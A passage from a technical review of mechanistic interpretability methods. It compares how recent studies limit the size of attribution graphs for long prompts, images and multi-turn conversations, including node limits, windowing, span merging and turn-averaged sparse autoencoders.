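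Longer graphs were also hard to read on Neuronpedia, because the interface gives each token a column and the columns become cramped as the prompt grows. The August update added an "Expand" button for prompts of more than 16 tokens, which spreads out the columns and lets the reader scroll sideways. Lin demonstrated it on a 60-token prompt. He described it as a simple first step towards handling prompts with hundreds or thousands of tokens, which reasoning models would bring because they write out long chains of thought. At 1,000 tokens, a reader would have to scroll through more than 16 times as many columns as in the demonstration, and both ends of an edge between distant tokens would rarely be on the screen together.

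Neuronpedia also accepts graphs computed elsewhere, with any software. The file format in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* has fields for the maximum number of feature nodes, the batch size and the pruning thresholds. These fields are all optional, so someone who opens a shared graph of a long prompt may be unable to tell whether a missing feature had little influence or was left out because of the limit on feature nodes.

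## How later studies kept their inputs and graphs within bounds

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 that compute attribution graphs use short inputs, limit how many features they trace, or both. The table compares five of them. Token counts follow the same rule as those for Anthropic's prompts.

| Study | Model | Input | Limit on the graph | Stated reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | 15–45 text tokens | 7,500 feature nodes | Other nodes are unlikely to matter; memory |
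| *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* | Gemma 2 2B | 3–10 text tokens | Features with the top 60–80% of influence | Easier reading |
| *CodeCircuit* | Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | Up to 550 characters | 8,192 feature nodes | Graph size and memory |
| *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 256 image tokens and a short text | 7,500 feature nodes | None given |
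| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1[schnell] | 1,024 image and 512 text positions | 1,000 backward passes | One pass per feature is infeasible |

Of the three text studies, only CodeCircuit excluded inputs for being too long. The other two used short prompts from the start, for reasons that have little to do with computation. The image studies could do less to limit input length, since a single image takes up hundreds of positions.

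### Short prompts by design

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested whether a model chooses a later word in advance and picks the words before it to match. In the main task, Qwen-3 models complete a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". The right article depends on "accountant", which the model hasn't written yet. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently got both articles right. In the graphs, the researchers found features for the planned word at the last position of the prompt. Setting these features to zero made models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Multiplying them by five made models that had wrongly preferred "a" more likely to write "an".

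The researchers also traced up to 100 rhyming couplets per model, with prompts of roughly 25 to 40 tokens. Larger models picked up the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and carried it into the second, but they seldom adapted the rest of the second line to fit the rhyme.

These tasks are simple because Qwen-3 models of this size struggle with harder planning, so longer prompts would not have helped. The researchers limited graphs to 7,500 nodes because they considered the remaining nodes unlikely to be important and because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. They don't report how much influence the 7,500 nodes carry.

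This probably matters little for the positive findings, because the researchers confirmed them by changing features in the original model. It could matter more where they found few planning features, as in a Spanish version of the task, where the model chooses between "el" and "la". They attributed that result to Qwen-3's weaker Spanish. But if they searched only the nodes within the limit, they would also have missed any planning feature with low influence. The paper doesn't say whether they searched beyond those nodes.

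The prompts printed in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* are even shorter, from three tokens ("Michael Jordan plays") to five ("The capital of Texas is"). Some graphs probably came from the ten-token Dallas prompt, since their feature labels include "Dallas" and "containing". The method keeps only a graph's most influential features, then groups them by how they respond to related prompts. Across five prompts, the average completeness score fell from 0.90 for the full graphs to 0.83 for the reduced ones, and the average replacement score fell from 0.70 to 0.54.

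One of the main findings depends on the prompts being short and regular. When the prompt named Oakland instead of Dallas, 25 of 39 features played the same role in the new graph. Those 25 came from layer 6 on average and the other 14 from around layer 16, which suggests that early layers handle the general structure of the question and later ones the particular answer. The comparison works because the two prompts match word for word apart from the names. Two long documents rarely match this closely, so the same test would need another way to pair positions.

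A later version, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596 interventions in four factual domains, and the labelled groups steered the model as predicted in all four. This is much better evidence that the labels are right, but only for factual recall.

### Code prompts of up to 550 characters

*CodeCircuit* tests whether attribution graphs reveal mistakes in code that a model has written. Gemma 2 2B wrote solutions to tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, and to Java and C++ translations of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each line as correct or incorrect. The researchers computed a graph for each line and summarised it in numbers such as its node count, its edge density and the total influence of its error nodes. They trained a classifier to predict the label from these numbers.

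They skipped prompts longer than 550 characters "to avoid excessively long contexts during tracing", and limited graphs to 8,192 feature nodes because of graph size and memory. They don't report prompt lengths in tokens, but 550 characters of text and code is roughly 140 to 180 tokens. This model has an estimated 1,352 active features per token, as calculated earlier, so a prompt of that length would have around 200,000 feature nodes, and the limit would allow about 4% of them.

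The classifier still beat the alternatives. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random incorrect line as more suspicious than a random correct one, was 80% on Python, 72% on C++ and 68% on Java. Guessing gives 50%, and methods that use the model's confidence or its internal vectors reached at most 51%, 59% and 58% on the same languages. But the detector is weak in practice, because to catch 95% of the incorrect Python lines, it would also have to flag 78% of the correct ones.

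The researchers also corrected a bug by suppressing a single feature in a graph. The model had written a binary search with the line "high = mid", which can loop forever. With the feature suppressed, it wrote "high = mid - 1" instead. A graph with a small share of the features can therefore contain a useful one, although the paper describes only this case in detail.

#### Text length as a hidden clue

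The growth of graphs with prompt length could also explain part of the classifier's success. GPT-4o was told to mark the first line that breaks the task's requirements, and every line after it, as incorrect, so incorrect lines tend to come late in a program. If each graph covers the text up to its line, late lines have longer prompts and more active features.

One of the classifier's inputs is the total number of active features, apparently counted before the limit applies, since otherwise almost every graph would have exactly 8,192. This count differs between correct and incorrect lines by about half a standard deviation. Because it also grows with prompt length, the classifier may partly be detecting how far into the program a line is.

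The same explanation would fit the results for longer programs. The AUROC on Python rose from about 80% for 10-line programs to nearly 92% for 30-line ones, which the researchers attribute to richer internal activity in longer sequences. But a longer program also has more late lines, and if it contains an error, most of those lines are labelled incorrect.

A classifier given only the line number and the length of the text would test this directly, but the paper reports no such baseline. The binary search result doesn't depend on the classifier, so the baseline's outcome wouldn't affect it.

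#### What skipping does to the sample

Skipping a long prompt leaves the other graphs intact but changes which cases the study covers. The effect depends on what the 550 characters include, which the paper doesn't specify.

If they include the instructions, the task description and all the code so far, the fixed instructions take up about 140 characters and leave around 400 for the rest. The rule would then remove the late lines of long programs, which contain a disproportionate share of the errors. For example, if the first mistake in a ten-line program is on line 7, lines 7 to 10 are incorrect and the error rate is 40%. If the limit falls after line 8, only two of the remaining eight lines are incorrect, and the rate drops to 25%.

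The remaining lines would also be easier because the rule would remove late lines, which often depend on a variable defined much earlier and so require the model to carry information over a long distance. Java and C++ usually need more characters than Python for the same algorithm, so the rule would cut off their programs sooner, and the three languages would no longer be compared on the same parts of each task.

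However, two details suggest that the limit covered less than the full text. The binary search program has about 270 characters of code before the error, and the instructions and task description printed in the paper bring the prompt to nearly 600, which is over the limit. Also, at that program's average of about 27 characters per line, 20 lines of code alone would reach the limit, yet the paper reports results for 30-line programs.

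If the limit covered only the instructions and the task description, the code could be any length. The skipped tasks would then be those with long descriptions, which tend to have more conditions to satisfy. MBPP descriptions are usually a sentence or two, so few tasks would be skipped.

Under either reading, the rule probably removed some of the harder cases, but the number could be anywhere from negligible to large. The final datasets contain 1,447 lines of Python (18% incorrect), 3,423 of C++ (33%) and 3,126 of Java (38%). The researchers don't report how many prompts they skipped. A breakdown of the skipped prompts by language, line number and label would settle most of the question without any tracing. They could also trace a random sample of the skipped prompts.

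### Images, which are long from the start

The language model in Gemma 3 4B receives every image as 256 tokens, more than twice the length of Anthropic's longest published prompt. Researchers can't shorten this input by choosing simpler words, as they can with text. The image encoder already compresses the picture by dividing it into 4,096 patches and pooling them, which reduces the number of positions by a factor of 16 and the size of a full adjacency matrix by a factor of 256.

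In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, the transcoders have 48 active features in each of 34 layers, or 1,632 per token. The image tokens alone would have about 418,000 feature nodes, and a full matrix of the edges between them would take 700 GB. Gemma 3 also lets image tokens attend to each other in both directions, so a source can come later in the sequence than its target. As a result, nearly half of all ordered pairs of these nodes can have an edge, instead of a quarter.

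The researchers used the circuit-tracer library's limit to keep graphs to 7,500 feature nodes, or 1.8% of the features on the image tokens. They also used 16-bit numbers to save memory. A graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, compared with a minute or two for a short text prompt in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3. Pruning usually left fewer than 2,000 features.

To interpret those features, the researchers looked for the images and texts that activate them. This took 20 GPU-hours for about 1,000 features, 60 times as long as computing the graph. Features active on image tokens are also harder to label than those active on words. The researchers made heat maps of the image regions behind each token, but these sometimes failed to pick out the relevant part.

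The graphs suggested that features combining visual and verbal meaning appear only from around layer 20. In one test, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet". When they suppressed visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the output changed to Earth-related concepts.

They also found many near-duplicate visual features in the graphs. Each duplicate uses up one of the 7,500 places, so these graphs may contain fewer distinct concepts than text graphs would under the same limit. They suggest that cross-layer transcoders could help. They don't report what share of the influence falls outside the limit, and their evidence is mostly individual case studies, so it is hard to tell what the graphs miss.

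#### A fixed budget of backward passes

The problem is larger in image generators. FLUX.1[schnell], the main model in *DifFRACT*, turns noise into a picture in four steps, each processing 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. The paper gives feature counts for a sister model, FLUX.1[dev], which has between 137 and 584 active features per image position, depending on the layer. Over the 16 layers with transcoders, this gives between 2.2 and 9.6 million feature nodes for the image positions alone.

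The researchers narrowed the task by having each graph explain one feature at one position and one step, and by training transcoders for only 16 of the model's 57 blocks. They used a greedy search with at most 1,000 backward passes, dropped edges with a weight below 0.001, and merged positions after tracing. Building a graph and testing its predictions took about 40 minutes on an H100.

The graphs were still informative. At the first step, 90% of the total edge weight in graphs for image features came from text positions. By the fourth step only 5% did, and most came from the picture itself. Interventions were consistent with this pattern. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72% of the pictures when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two.

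To test the budget, the researchers compared 500 passes with 1,500 on 30 targets. They switched off features in the original model and checked how well the graph predicted the effects. With the larger budget, the rank correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.69, while the pruned graphs doubled in size. This supports using a small budget to describe the main features. But the test covers only the 30 most influential features in each graph, so it would barely detect weak features left out by the budget, even if there were many of them.

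*DifFRACT* accounts for the features its search leaves out better than the other studies do. When the search budget runs out, the program sums the contributions of unexplored features in special error nodes, one for each layer and position, and does not prune them. A graph dominated by these nodes needs a larger budget, while one dominated by ordinary error nodes needs better transcoders.

In the pruned graphs for image features, feature nodes account for 46% of the target's value, excluding its constant part. The two kinds of error nodes account for 30%, the model's inputs account for 12%, and thresholds and pruning remove the rest. For text features, feature nodes account for 84%. The published breakdown combines the two kinds of error, so a reader can't tell how much of the 30% a larger budget would recover.

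### Selecting what to trace in a long answer

A study can also keep the whole text but select which targets to trace or which nodes to include. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens of a model's written reasoning and uses them to build a compact graph for each sentence. This reduces the number of graphs, but each one still has to account for all the text before its target.

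*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* limits its graphs' nodes to features that represent what changed when a model learned to reason. The edges still include the original model's contribution.

In the graph for the word "Wait", the researchers found no meaningful input from "70", the answer the model had just proposed. They did find input from earlier words that signal backtracking, which is consistent with the model tending to repeat such words. A graph restricted to the last few tokens might have missed those earlier words.

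### Cutting the text or restricting positions

A researcher who has a 1,000-token prompt but can trace only 100 positions could delete the first 900 tokens and trace the rest, or run the model on the full prompt and trace features only at the last 100 positions. The graphs would be about the same size, but the first would describe how the model processes the shortened prompt, while the second would describe part of how it processes the full prompt.

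A prompt might be a set of notes for house guests that begins "The spare key is in the blue tin." About 980 tokens on the boiler, the bins and the wifi follow, and the notes end "To get the spare key, open the". The model continues with "blue".

The table compares the options at 235 active features per token, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| | Full graph | Last 100 positions | Text cut to 100 tokens |
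|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model reads | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Backward passes for features | 235,000 | 23,500 | 23,500 |
| Passes × positions | 235 million | 23.5 million | 2.35 million |
| Memory for the matrix | 221 GB | 2.2 GB | 2.2 GB |

#### Cutting changes the prompt

Without the first sentence, the model has no information about the blue tin. It might continue with "drawer", and the graph would correctly explain a different answer.

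Cutting also changes the model's activity at the positions that remain. Each head's attention weights add up to 1 at every position. Suppose a head at the last position gives 0.6 of its attention to the first sentence and 0.4 to the last 100 tokens. If nothing else changed, deleting all the text before those 100 tokens would multiply the remaining weights by 2.5 to bring their sum back to 1. The vectors at the remaining positions would also change, because they had included information from the deleted text. Some features would switch off and others on.

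In the planning study, the researchers put one complete example sentence, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", before the sentence they wanted to trace. Without it, the models didn't recognise the pattern and produced words other than "a" or "an". Cutting the example would have shortened the prompt from 15 tokens to 6, but it would also have removed the behaviour under study.

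The first check is to compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after cutting the prompt. If the probability of "blue" falls from 90% to 1%, the cut prompt can't be used to explain the original answer. This check takes two forward passes and no tracing, so there is little reason to skip it.

A shortened prompt must produce the same output as the full one, but that alone doesn't make it a good substitute. Suppose a long document mentions early on that Austin is the capital of Texas, and ends "The capital of Texas is". The model may well answer "Austin" with or without the early text, but it might copy the word in the full document, while in the cut version it has to recall the fact. A second check compares the features at the last 100 positions in both runs. If most of the strong features are the same and have similar activations, the cut prompt is a reasonable substitute. If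 they differ a lot, the matching answer is probably a coincidence.

#### Restricting positions leaves a remainder

Restricting positions avoids these problems because the model still reads all 1,000 tokens. The answer is still "blue", and the activations, attention weights, and edges between features in the last 100 positions are the same as in the full graph. The contributions of the other 900 positions appear only as an unexplained remainder.

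When the model completes a rhyming couplet by writing "laid" to rhyme with "stayed", a graph restricted to the second line would contain features for the rhyme sound but not their source in the first line. That source is important because rhyming accuracy fell from 100% to below 20% in all but the smallest model when the researchers suppressed end-of-line features at just the last word of the first line.

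For a single target, the remainder is its pre-activation minus the constant and all the edges from inside the window. If the "say blue" feature at the last position has a pre-activation of 6.0 with no constant, and features, tokens and errors in the window contribute 1.8, the remainder is 4.2, or 70% of the pre-activation.

This subtraction could reduce the computation needed. Attention carries information only forward, so no path between two positions in the final window can pass through the earlier text. A backward pass could therefore stop at the edge of the window, and the total work would fall to about the same 2.35 million as for the cut text, plus one full forward pass.

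However, the shortcut gives only a net figure, in which positive and negative contributions can cancel out. Full-length passes avoid this by giving each omitted source its own weight, so the program can add up the absolute values.

The remainder's share of the whole graph is then its influence on the output. Suppose the logit for "blue" receives 60% of its input from the "say blue" feature, 15% from other features in the window, 10% from errors there and 15% directly from omitted positions. The omitted positions also supply 70% of the input to "say blue" and 20% of the input to the other features. If the rest comes from tokens and errors in the window, the remainder's influence is

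0.15 + 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.60

60% of the influence on "blue" comes from outside the window of the last 100 positions, so the graph leaves out the main reason for the answer. A low figure, such as 5%, would mean the window is enough for this token, at least under frozen attention.

Full-length passes also show where the remainder comes from. If the nine tokens of the first sentence contribute 0.50 of the 0.60, the program can add those positions to the window, which takes about 2,100 (9%) more backward passes and reduces the remainder to 0.10. The cut prompt's graph can't show this, because the first sentence was removed before the graph was made. If the remainder were instead spread evenly over the 900 omitted positions, adding nine of them would recover only 0.006, and no small window would be enough.

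## Grouping tokens into spans or conversation turns

When no small window is enough, a researcher can keep every position but merge each feature's nodes across a sentence, a paragraph or a whole conversation turn. Merging ten positions into one cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and possible edges by a factor of about a hundred, but the graph no longer shows what happened at each position.

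### The same feature at nearby positions

Many nodes in a graph are nearly identical. Lindsey and colleagues describe features that are "smeared" across the text in their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same feature is often active at many nearby positions, and its nodes typically have similar incoming and outgoing edges. They take this as a sign that some features maintain a steady record of the context. A reader learns little more from ten nodes of such a feature than from one. The observation is informal, and they don't report how many features behave this way or how many positions each one covers.

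Merging can also save backward passes. When the targets are one feature at ten neighbouring positions and their edges are similar, the reader needs only the sum of their rows, which one backward pass started from all ten can compute.

Some features are much better suited to grouping across tokens than others. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct the vector they read. They found that after a feature activates, the residual stream keeps pointing partly in that feature's direction over later tokens, and that this signal fades at very different rates for different features. The signal fades faster in text made of unrelated sentences, so part of it seems to depend on the document staying on one subject.

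Luo and colleagues then trained an SAE in which each feature has a fading memory:

state now = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × new activation

Training sets a separate λ for each feature. At λ = 0.5, the state decays by half after one token. At 0.999, the highest value allowed, this takes about 690 tokens. Most features learned short memories and a few learned long ones, so any fixed span length is probably too long for most features and too short for a few. Unlike averaging, this design preserves the order of the tokens, but Luo and colleagues don't build attribution graphs with it.

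### Merging positions into labelled spans

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues had already merged positions in a different kind of graph in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). They trace circuits whose nodes are a model's own MLPs and attention heads, with a separate copy of each at every position. These graphs are large even for a single sentence.

| Task | Example | Edges, GPT-2 small | Edges, Llama 3 8B |
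|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | 593,000 | 25.7 million |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | 424,000 | – |
| Winobias | A sentence about two professions, then a question about whom "she" refers to | – | 33.8 million |

The paper prints the Greater-Than figure with a misplaced comma, but its description of the graph supports 424,000. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives about 32,500 edges among the components at one position. Each pair of positions adds 432 edges, three per head. For twelve tokens, the total is almost exactly 424,000 edges.

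By the same arithmetic, the graph at first grows nearly in proportion to prompt length. Edges between positions become the majority at about 150 tokens, and a 1,000-token prompt would have about 250 million total edges.

To merge positions, Haklay and colleagues write a schema for each task, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains in the same order. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both fill the subject span, despite their different lengths. For the indirect-object task, the researchers' own schema divides the example's 14 tokens into nine spans. The program scores every edge between individual positions, sums the scores of edges that connect the same two spans, and averages the sums over 500 prompts. It then builds a circuit starting from the output, adding the strongest available edge at each step.

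The spans make the circuit smaller and easier to read, and they let researchers combine prompts of different lengths. They don't reduce the computation, because the program scores every token-level edge before it merges any. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also merges after scoring, by averaging the token-to-token scores over each pair of sentences, but its graphs have no features.

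#### Choosing the spans

Haklay and colleagues compared their circuits with ones that treat each component as equally relevant at every position. They removed everything outside a circuit and checked how often the model still produced the same next token. Circuits with spans reached high agreement at much smaller sizes. Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as human ones, provided the language model was also given a list of the tokens that most affected the answer.

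Without that list, the language model put all four digits of the war's starting year into one span. The human schema separates the century from the last two digits, which the answer has to exceed. The circuit with the single span agreed with the full model less often at small sizes, though it did better at larger ones. A poor choice of spans can therefore hide a distinction the task depends on, even in a 12-token sentence.

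Adding up scores across positions also lets positive and negative effects cancel. On the indirect-object task, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges twice, once with this cancellation and once using absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17% between the two rankings, compared with about 4% between different samples of prompts. Using spans limits cancellation to positions within the same span, and using absolute values prevents it.

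Totals can also rank an edge with small effects at many positions above an edge with one large effect. Haklay and colleagues count this as an error, which is right for their tasks, where the answer depends on one name or number. The same ranking would help with the review that has a mildly negative feature at every position, because a single merged node would account for half the score for "disappointing".

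### Autoencoders trained on the average of a turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, merge positions before they extract any features. An ordinary SAE reads the residual stream vector x at one position. Its encoder, enc, turns the vector into a short list of active features, and its decoder, dec, rebuilds the vector from them. A turn-averaged SAE does the same with the average over the n tokens of a turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant:

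x̄ = (1/n) Σ x_t

loss = ‖x̄ − dec(enc(x̄))‖²

The average has as many entries as any single vector, so existing SAE code works without changes.

They trained these SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Each SAE has 32,768 features, of which k = 128 are active on average. The assistant's side of the data contains about 266 million tokens in 1.58 million turns, about 170 tokens per turn. One pass through the turn averages took an hour and a half on four H100 GPUs.

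Averaging favours broad concepts because a signal for the topic or tone appears at most positions and keeps nearly its full strength, while signals for particular words differ from token to token and mostly disappear. For example, one answer in the data wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, while the strongest features of an ordinary per-token SAE covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake.

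In larger comparisons, Claude judged which of two feature lists described a turn more completely, and it chose the turn-averaged list 88% of the time. But when Claude had to identify the right turn among ten candidates, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with the most strongly active per-token features. The completeness result is also somewhat fragile. In one check, supplying the start of the judge's answer reduced its preference to chance, although three other set-ups still favoured the turn-averaged features.

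A follow-up from another group, *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gain from averaging over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In a random sample of the chunk-averaged SAE's features, 35% represented high-level concepts, compared with 17% for a per-token SAE. The researchers also looked for features that detect backtracking, where a text abandons one plan for another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the chunk-averaged SAE still detected 66% of cases, while per-token SAEs detected under 5%.

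Wang and colleagues object that training an SAE to reconstruct an average still rewards it for capturing any wording or formatting that survives the averaging. So they trained another version to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk. This version was better at matching passages from the same document that share few words. They don't build attribution graphs with either version.

### Graphs with one node per feature and turn

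Der and colleagues trained SAEs at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21 and used them to build attribution graphs with the circuit-tracer framework. Each node represents one feature in one layer over one whole turn. With 128 active features in each of the four layers, a turn has about 512 feature nodes, however long it is. A graph with separate nodes for each token would have about 512 feature nodes per token.

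| Conversation | Feature nodes, by turn | Feature nodes, by token | Matrix, by turn | Matrix, by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn, 1,000 tokens | 512 | 512,000 | 1 MB | 1 TB |
| 10 turns, 250 tokens | 5,120 | 128,000 | 105 MB | 66 GB |
| 20 turns, 10,000 tokens | 10,240 | 5.1 million | 420 MB | 105 TB |
| 200 turns, 100,000 tokens | 102,400 | 51 million | 42 GB | 10,500 TB |

Grouping tokens by turn divides the number of nodes by the average number of tokens per turn, so the reduction is largest when turns are long. The graph still grows with the number of turns, and its size would stay constant only if the spans grew in proportion to the text.

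These graphs are also coarser in depth, because their features describe the residual stream at four layers, while a transcoder graph has features for every MLP. An edge from layer 6 to layer 11 therefore combines the effects of all the layers in between. Covering all 28 layers of the model would take 3,584 nodes per turn.

#### The edge formula

The weight of an edge from feature A in one turn to feature B in the same turn or a later one is

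W(A→B) = (1/n_A) Σ a_t (d_A · g_t)

The sum runs over the n_A tokens of the source turn. Here a_t is A's activation at token t, and d_A is A's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The gradient g_t measures how a small change in the residual stream at token t affects B's pre-activation, averaged over the target turn. For a turn-averaged SAE, a_t is the same at every token, so the weight is that value times the average of d_A · g_t.

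One backward pass can compute all the edges into B. The program divides B's encoder vector by the number of tokens in the target turn, inserts the result at each of those tokens, and backpropagates. This works because the encoder is linear before its threshold is applied, so the average of the pre-activations equals the pre-activation of the average. A 1,000-token turn then needs about 512 passes instead of 512,000, though each pass still covers the whole text.

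Der and colleagues divide by the length of the source turn because the average activation doesn't depend on length, and they don't want the edge weights to depend on it either. The division also weakens edges from long turns relative to those from short ones. Suppose an attention head splits its attention equally between a 10-token question and a 1,000-token document, and the same feature is equally active in both. Summed over tokens, the two effects on the target would be equal. After the division, the question's edge is 100 times stronger, because each of its tokens received 100 times as much attention.

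The weights therefore measure effect per source token. To find which turn mattered most, a researcher should probably multiply each weight by the length of its source turn in tokens. Otherwise, pruning could discard a long document that had a large total effect.

### Testing the turn-level graphs

For comparison, Der and colleagues also built turn-level graphs from a per-token SAE. They computed each feature's activations token by token, then merged its effects over the turn. None of their tests includes a full graph with separate nodes for each token, so the tests don't measure how much of such a graph a turn-level version preserves.

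#### Finding the relevant paragraph

One test used a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. Each of its 12 paragraphs gave a different instruction and counted as a turn. The researchers asked eight questions that each called for one of the instructions, and measured what share of the system prompt's influence came from the paragraph with that instruction. For all eight questions, the share was higher than for a neutral request.

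The differences were small, from 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", the share of the paragraph on mathematics rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, still below the 8.3% that an equal split would give it. The paragraph with the assistant's name had 20.2% even for the neutral request. Choosing the paragraph with the largest share would usually give the wrong one, so the method needs a baseline. Per-token features gave nearly the same results, so this test shows no advantage from training on averages.

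#### A conversation that breaks down

The other case is a real 14-turn conversation in which the model first refuses a user's requests, then complies, and finally produces repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Pruning with the usual thresholds reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. That was still a lot to read, and the researchers picked out the main path by hand.

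That path runs back from a feature for repetitive text at layer 21 to one for jailbreak prompts at layer 16, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With merged per-token features, the path led to chemical names and JSON, a data format, which didn't explain the repetition. This is the best evidence that turn-level features can make a long conversation readable. But it comes from one conversation, and the researchers don't report suppressing the jailbreak feature to see whether the repetition stops.

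#### Interventions and completeness

They tested edges more systematically on 300 other conversations of two, four or six turns. For each of the 40 strongest edges between layers in a conversation, they added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target. Over three kinds of SAE, this made 36,000 interventions. The direction of the change matched the sign of the edge almost every time. The sizes matched less well, with the weakest match for turn-averaged features, and the match got worse as conversations got longer.

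Part of the mismatch may come from the test. The edge weight includes the source's activation and is divided by the length of the source's turn, but the test adds the same vector at every token, regardless of activation or turn length. So the weights and the measured effects would not be exactly proportional even if the model were linear.

Turn-averaged features also had the lowest completeness and replacement scores. Both scores rose with the length of the conversation for every kind of SAE, while edge accuracy fell, so a high completeness score on a long conversation doesn't mean that its edges are accurate. Der and colleagues suggest that this may happen because longer conversations spread the computation over more features, but they haven't tested this. The paper also doesn't specify whether the error nodes include the token-level detail that averaging removes. If they don't, the scores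 for turn-averaged graphs are too high.

### What averaging removes

Der and colleagues score reconstructions by dividing the squared error by the squared size of the original vectors, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting zero everywhere.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

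The turn-averaged SAE has an error of 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than predicting zero (an error of 1). This somewhat exaggerates how much detail averaging loses. Using the reconstructed average for every token in the turn would give an error below 1, so the 1.799 must come from running single tokens through an SAE trained only on averages. The error reflects unfamiliar input as well as missing detail. The per-token SAE likewise reconstructs averages poorly, though to a lesser degree.

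Whether the loss matters depends on the question. Suppose a customer writes a 1,000-token complaint and the model replies with an apology. If a feature for frustration has an activation of about 2 throughout the message, its average is also about 2, and the graph can show an edge from it to the apologetic tone of the reply. The loss also matters little for questions about topic, style, persona or which earlier turn set off a refusal.

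The notes for house guests are different, because the answer "blue" depends on one sentence in 1,000 tokens. A feature for the blue tin with an activation of 9 at a single token adds only 0.009 to the average, so it would almost certainly not be among the 128 active features. The graph might show that the answer depends on household instructions, but not why the answer is "blue".

Averaging also hides the order of events within a turn. A user might write "Book a table for two. Actually, make it three." The average contains both numbers but doesn't directly mark which came last. Some of the order may survive, because the vector at "three" already contains information about earlier words, but the graph can't show the model replacing one number with the other.

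Averaging hides brief internal steps in the same way. In the rhyming couplet, the features for planned words such as "rabbit" were active only at the line break, one of about 22 positions. Lindsey and colleagues also found that features for harmful requests often fire on the line breaks between a user's request and the model's reply. An average gives those tokens no more weight than any other. Der and colleagues acknowledge that models concentrate information at certain tokens, but leave how this interacts with averaging to future work.

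Very long turns add a capacity problem, because a 30,000-token paper gets the same 128 features per layer as a one-line reply. Der and colleagues ran two documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens through the SAE, each as a single span about 150 times longer than the average training example. The resulting features still described the documents well. For a paper on rendering grass in computer graphics, they included computer graphics and AI research, both of which the per-token list missed. But the researchers chose these two documents from about 50, and they examined only lists of features, without building graphs.

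#### The nested design

Der and colleagues' answer to the loss of detail is to train one SAE for both jobs. Their nested SAE divides its 32,768 features into two halves. The inner half has to reconstruct the turn average by itself, and all the features together have to reconstruct each token:

loss = Σ ‖dec(enc(x_t)) − x_t‖² + ‖dec_inner(enc_inner(x̄)) − x̄‖²

The result is nearly as accurate as a specialised SAE on either task. It also has the highest completeness and replacement scores of the three, ahead of the per-token SAE. An earlier attempt used two separate SAEs, one for the turn's average and one for each token's difference from it. This made attribution between the two sets of features impossible, because shifting every token in a turn by the same amount leaves the differences unchanged.

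The nested SAE describes whole turns less well. In the comparisons of completeness, its feature lists won at most 32% of the time. Its published graphs still have one node for each feature in each turn, so they don't show the SAE's token-level detail.

Some of that detail would be easy to recover. An edge weight is a sum over the tokens of the source turn, and the backward pass computes every term. A program could keep these terms for the strongest edges and show which tokens contributed most, without further passes. Readers could then see where in the source turn an edge comes from, but the target would still be an average.

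The method works with any division of the text, and shorter spans would help more. If each sentence in the house guests' notes were its own span, the feature for the blue tin would average 1 over its nine-token sentence, instead of 0.009 over the whole message. With 50 sentences, the graph would have 25,600 feature nodes, compared with 512 for a single turn and 512,000 for individual tokens. Der and colleagues trained on whole turns, so someone would first have to check that the features still work on spans this short.

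## The added cost of explaining attention between tokens

A standard attribution graph freezes the attention patterns, so it shows what attention carried from one position to another, but not why the model attended where it did. Explaining that requires looking at pairs of features, and a prompt has several hundred times as many pairs to consider as its graph has edges.

### What the standard graph leaves out

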